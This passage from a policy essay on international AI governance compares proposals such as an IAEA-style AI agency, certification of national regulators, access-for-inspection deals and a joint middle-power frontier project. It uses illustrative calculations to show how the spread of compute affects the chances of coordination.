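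Renting out chips gives the host less control than it appears to, because a customer can train a model on them and then copy it to its own machines, where a few dozen chips may be enough to run it. To keep control, the host would have to monitor what customers train or keep the finished models on its own machines, which would make customers even more dependent on it. The arrangement also doesn't restrain the host, so it works best as an addition to a treaty that does.

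### An inspectorate on the nuclear model

Belfield's second proposal is an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. It would set safety standards for frontier models, check whether members follow them, and help members share the benefits of AI. It could grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, starting with simple checks, such as whether companies have published the safety policies they promised. Remote monitoring of chips and visits to data centres would come later. The IAEA took about thirteen years to agree on its standard terms for inspections.

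An agency that counts chips seems well suited to a world with many compute holders, since counting takes little more work in thirty countries than in two. 92% of UN members have joined its nuclear counterpart, the International Atomic Energy Agency.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) see a problem with modelling an AI agency on the IAEA. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA verifies the promises of states without nuclear weapons. The AI developers that most need checking are in the two leading states, the United States and China, which an agency built on the nuclear bargain would not inspect. If it did inspect the leading companies, its staff would learn how to build frontier models, and some of that knowledge would probably reach rivals. The IAEA also refers violations to the UN Security Council, where both states have vetoes.

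Belfield thinks an agency without China is more likely than one with it, because China is angry about export controls and the US fears espionage. Such an agency could still spread good practice among US allies. But it couldn't assure Washington about what Chinese laboratories were doing, and any limit on frontier training would need China's participation.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

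Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, each country's regulator would inspect companies, and an international organisation would inspect the regulators. The organisation would certify countries that had adopted the common standards and could enforce them. The standards might require licences for training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, for the companies that carry them out, and for data centres with more than 1,000 AI chips. Because only the national regulator would inspect a company, the company's secrets would mostly stay in its own country.

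Members would enforce the certificate through trade. They would refuse products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. Certification could also require a country to write these restrictions into its own law. The restrictions would then apply automatically, and a government that wanted to spare an offender would have to change the law.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the problem of group size. Suppose access to each other member's market is worth 5 a year to a member, and following the rules costs each member 40. A country that leaves saves 40 but loses market access worth 5 a year for each remaining member.

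| Members | Value of access for each | Gain from staying |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | −35 |
| 8 | 35 | −5 |
| 9 | 40 | 0 |
| 10 | 45 | 5 |
| 30 | 145 | 105 |

In a certification scheme with thirty members, nobody wants to leave. With ten, everyone gains a little, but if two leave, the other eight would be better off leaving too. Certification is thus one of the few designs that get stronger as more participants join, and one of the hardest to start with only a few. Founders with very large markets, such as the United States, China and the European Union, could overcome this problem. Trager and colleagues warn of the reverse case, in which a few key markets leave and others follow.

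Similar arrangements exist in other industries. Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, when governments founded the International Civil Aviation Organization, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of the decline. The Financial Action Task Force, which publicly lists countries with weak rules against money laundering, may be a closer match. Compliance with its recommendations rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022, although many of those countries had no say in writing them.

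AI certification would start from a more varied set of laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that nearly all the jurisdictions address the same four functions, in similar terms and with the same few international texts as models, but differ in almost everything else. Of the seventeen that define which models their rules cover, fifteen use a written description or the type of content a model produces, and only the European Union and South Korea add a numerical threshold. The same model could therefore need a licence in South Korea but fall outside the rules in Singapore, where coverage depends only on the type of output.

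Certifiers could deal with this by judging results instead of wording, as the Financial Action Task Force partly does. That takes more judgement, and each of the thirty countries could dispute its assessment. Countries with small budgets could avoid some of the work, because the organisation would offer to monitor companies for them.

Two of the design's weaknesses have little to do with how many states hold compute. The design covers only civilian AI, so a government could move a dangerous project into its defence ministry. Other states would also hesitate to revoke the United States' certificate, because they would then have to stop buying most of the world's best AI products. The penalty is strongest against countries with little AI to sell, which are generally less dangerous.

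### Access in return for inspection

Several of these designs reward states for accepting inspectors. Belfield would offer chips, Scher and colleagues would offer AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and Trager and colleagues want an organisation to share safe AI technology with poorer members. The nuclear agency has made the same trade since the 1950s. The obvious objection is that giving states chips creates new compute holders, just as help with civilian reactors brought some states closer to a bomb.

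How serious this is depends on the training limit that inspectors enforce. Suppose that 28 new members each receive 50,000 H100s, about the cap that the abandoned Diffusion Rule set for most countries. Together they would hold 1.4 million, enough for eight or nine simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's. A single country would need almost ten months for one such run, which gives inspectors time to notice, but it could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 14 hours. A generous reward is therefore compatible with a high training limit but would be very risky under a low one.

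Suppliers can make chips safer to offer as a reward. Belfield suggests limiting how fast the chips can exchange data, which would make them hard to combine into a large training cluster but still let them run trained models.

Access to models is safer still, because the provider keeps the hardware and can withdraw the service within a day. Its value as a reward depends on what a state can get without it. According to Abecassis and colleagues, the best open-weight models trail the closed ones by about three months in some abilities and by more than six months overall. A state that refused inspections would therefore fall perhaps half a year behind, which might matter a great deal to its army but very little to its health ministry. The reward loses value each time a developer releases the weights of a powerful model.

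### A joint project of middle powers

Abecassis and colleagues want middle powers to stop depending on such offers and build frontier AI together. They call these countries "bridge powers", meaning those with talent, data and some computing power but too little of each to stay at the frontier alone. They argue that such a country must now either rely on American or Chinese models, which lets the supplier cut it off or use its data, or avoid them and fall behind economically and militarily.

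Training is the part worth sharing, because its cost is the same however many countries use the model. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $500 million in 2025, and that the leading cluster will cost about $21 billion. Few middle powers could pay that every year, but ten together might be able to. A joint project would have a few central sites, and its members would share the costs and the right to use the models, somewhat as European countries share the physics laboratory CERN.

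The compute that Abecassis and colleagues count on looks too small. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If frontier training runs keep growing fivefold a year, a run at the end of 2027 would need about 9 million H100s for three months. Even if each European chip did the work of three H100s, the five sites together would supply only a sixth of that. Growth may slow before then, because the leading developers will find it harder to keep raising their share of the world's chips. Abecassis and colleagues concede that keeping up would probably take much more investment, and hope to make up some of the difference with better methods, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. They also assume continued access to chips that mostly come from American companies, so Washington could stop the project at least as long as that remains true.

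The joint project's effect on coordination depends on whether its members would have caught up separately. In most versions of the race model described earlier, more teams mean a higher risk of disaster, so one joint project is better than eight national ones that all catch up. But the national projects would probably not catch up, so the joint project might add a competitor at the frontier. Its members say they would develop AI more responsibly than private companies do, but they would also be behind and in a hurry, which is when a developer has the most reason to cut corners.

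### Why the leader would accept limits

All of these designs except the joint project ask something of the United States, which has the most to give up. Its reasoning can be put simply. Let *V* be the value to the leader of staying ahead, *D* the harm that an AI catastrophe would do to it, *p*₀ the chance of such a catastrophe without an agreement, and *p*₁ the chance with one. If staying ahead has no effect on these chances, the leader gains from giving up its lead when

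(*p*₀ − *p*₁)*D* > *V*.

Suppose *V* is 10 and *D* is 200. An agreement that lowers the risk from 10% to 4% is worth 12 to the leader, so the leader should accept. If it lowers the risk only to 6%, it is worth 8, and the leader should refuse.

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up the American lead and that neither Washington nor Beijing is worried enough to sign it. They think this would change if leaders understood the danger, since even a 10% chance of human extinction should outweigh any lead. In terms of the formula, they believe *D* is enormous. American officials who describe the lead as the best protection against dangerous Chinese models have a different objection, that giving it up would raise *p*₁.

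The spread of compute can push this calculation either way. If new holders stay outside the agreement, *p*₁ remains high and the leader gets less for its restraint. But if they will catch up anyway, the lead won't last, and *V* falls. Negotiators can also win over the leader by asking less of it, as the supplier treaty and certification do. The United States could keep its lead under both, so neither would do much to slow an American developer that was moving too fast.

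### Whether more holders could make agreement easier

Abecassis and colleagues reverse the argument that coordination becomes harder as compute spreads. They think that a world with two AI powers produces rules that suit those two, or no rules at all, and that other countries will get a real say only when they have something to bargain with. A joint frontier model would give its members bargaining power and keep the United States and China from setting the rules alone. They also expect it to attract researchers who dislike the secrecy of private laboratories, which might push those laboratories to behave better. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, though that figure includes many who now work for American companies.

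Owning data centres could also make a state easier to hold to its promises. A country that has spent billions on buildings and power lines for data centres loses much more when suppliers refuse to sell it chips than a country that has none.

A small calculation shows where bargaining power would come from if an agreement failed unless it covered a certain share of the world's chips. The calculation uses the earlier example, in which the United States has 72% of compute, China has 10% and eighteen other states have 1% each.

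| Share the agreement has to cover | Who can block it |
|---|---|
| 80% | The United States alone, or China together with any eleven small holders |
| 95% | The United States, China, or any six small holders together |
| 99.2% | Any single holder |

The last row shows the share that leaves too few chips for one training run the size of Grok 4's. At that share, a state with 1% of the world's compute has as much power to stop the agreement as the United States. People who think the spread of compute makes coordination harder worry about this veto. Abecassis and colleagues call the same power leverage, and which word fits depends on what the small holders ask for. Everyone may be safer if they demand that the leaders test their models more carefully, but the agreement gets weaker or more expensive if they demand cheaper chips or an exemption for their own companies.

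There is little reason to expect the first kind of demand in particular. Abecassis and colleagues promise economic growth and stronger armed forces as well as better rules. Malaysia used its position as a host of data centres to prevent limits on investors from outside the United States. No AI agreement so far seems to include a safety rule that a middle power secured through its compute.

States can also have leverage without compute. The Netherlands has it because of ASML's chipmaking machines. The European Union has about 5% of the world's AI compute, yet American developers have to follow its AI Act to sell there. Governments that want a larger say for middle powers could therefore give them seats and votes without first helping them build clusters.

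The thesis is most convincing for a bloc. If the eighteen small holders negotiated as one, an agreement covering 99.2% of the world's chips would need three signatories instead of twenty. One of them, the bloc, would represent countries that now have almost no influence over the other two. The eighteen would first have to agree among themselves and find a way to stop members from making separate deals with Washington or Beijing for chips.
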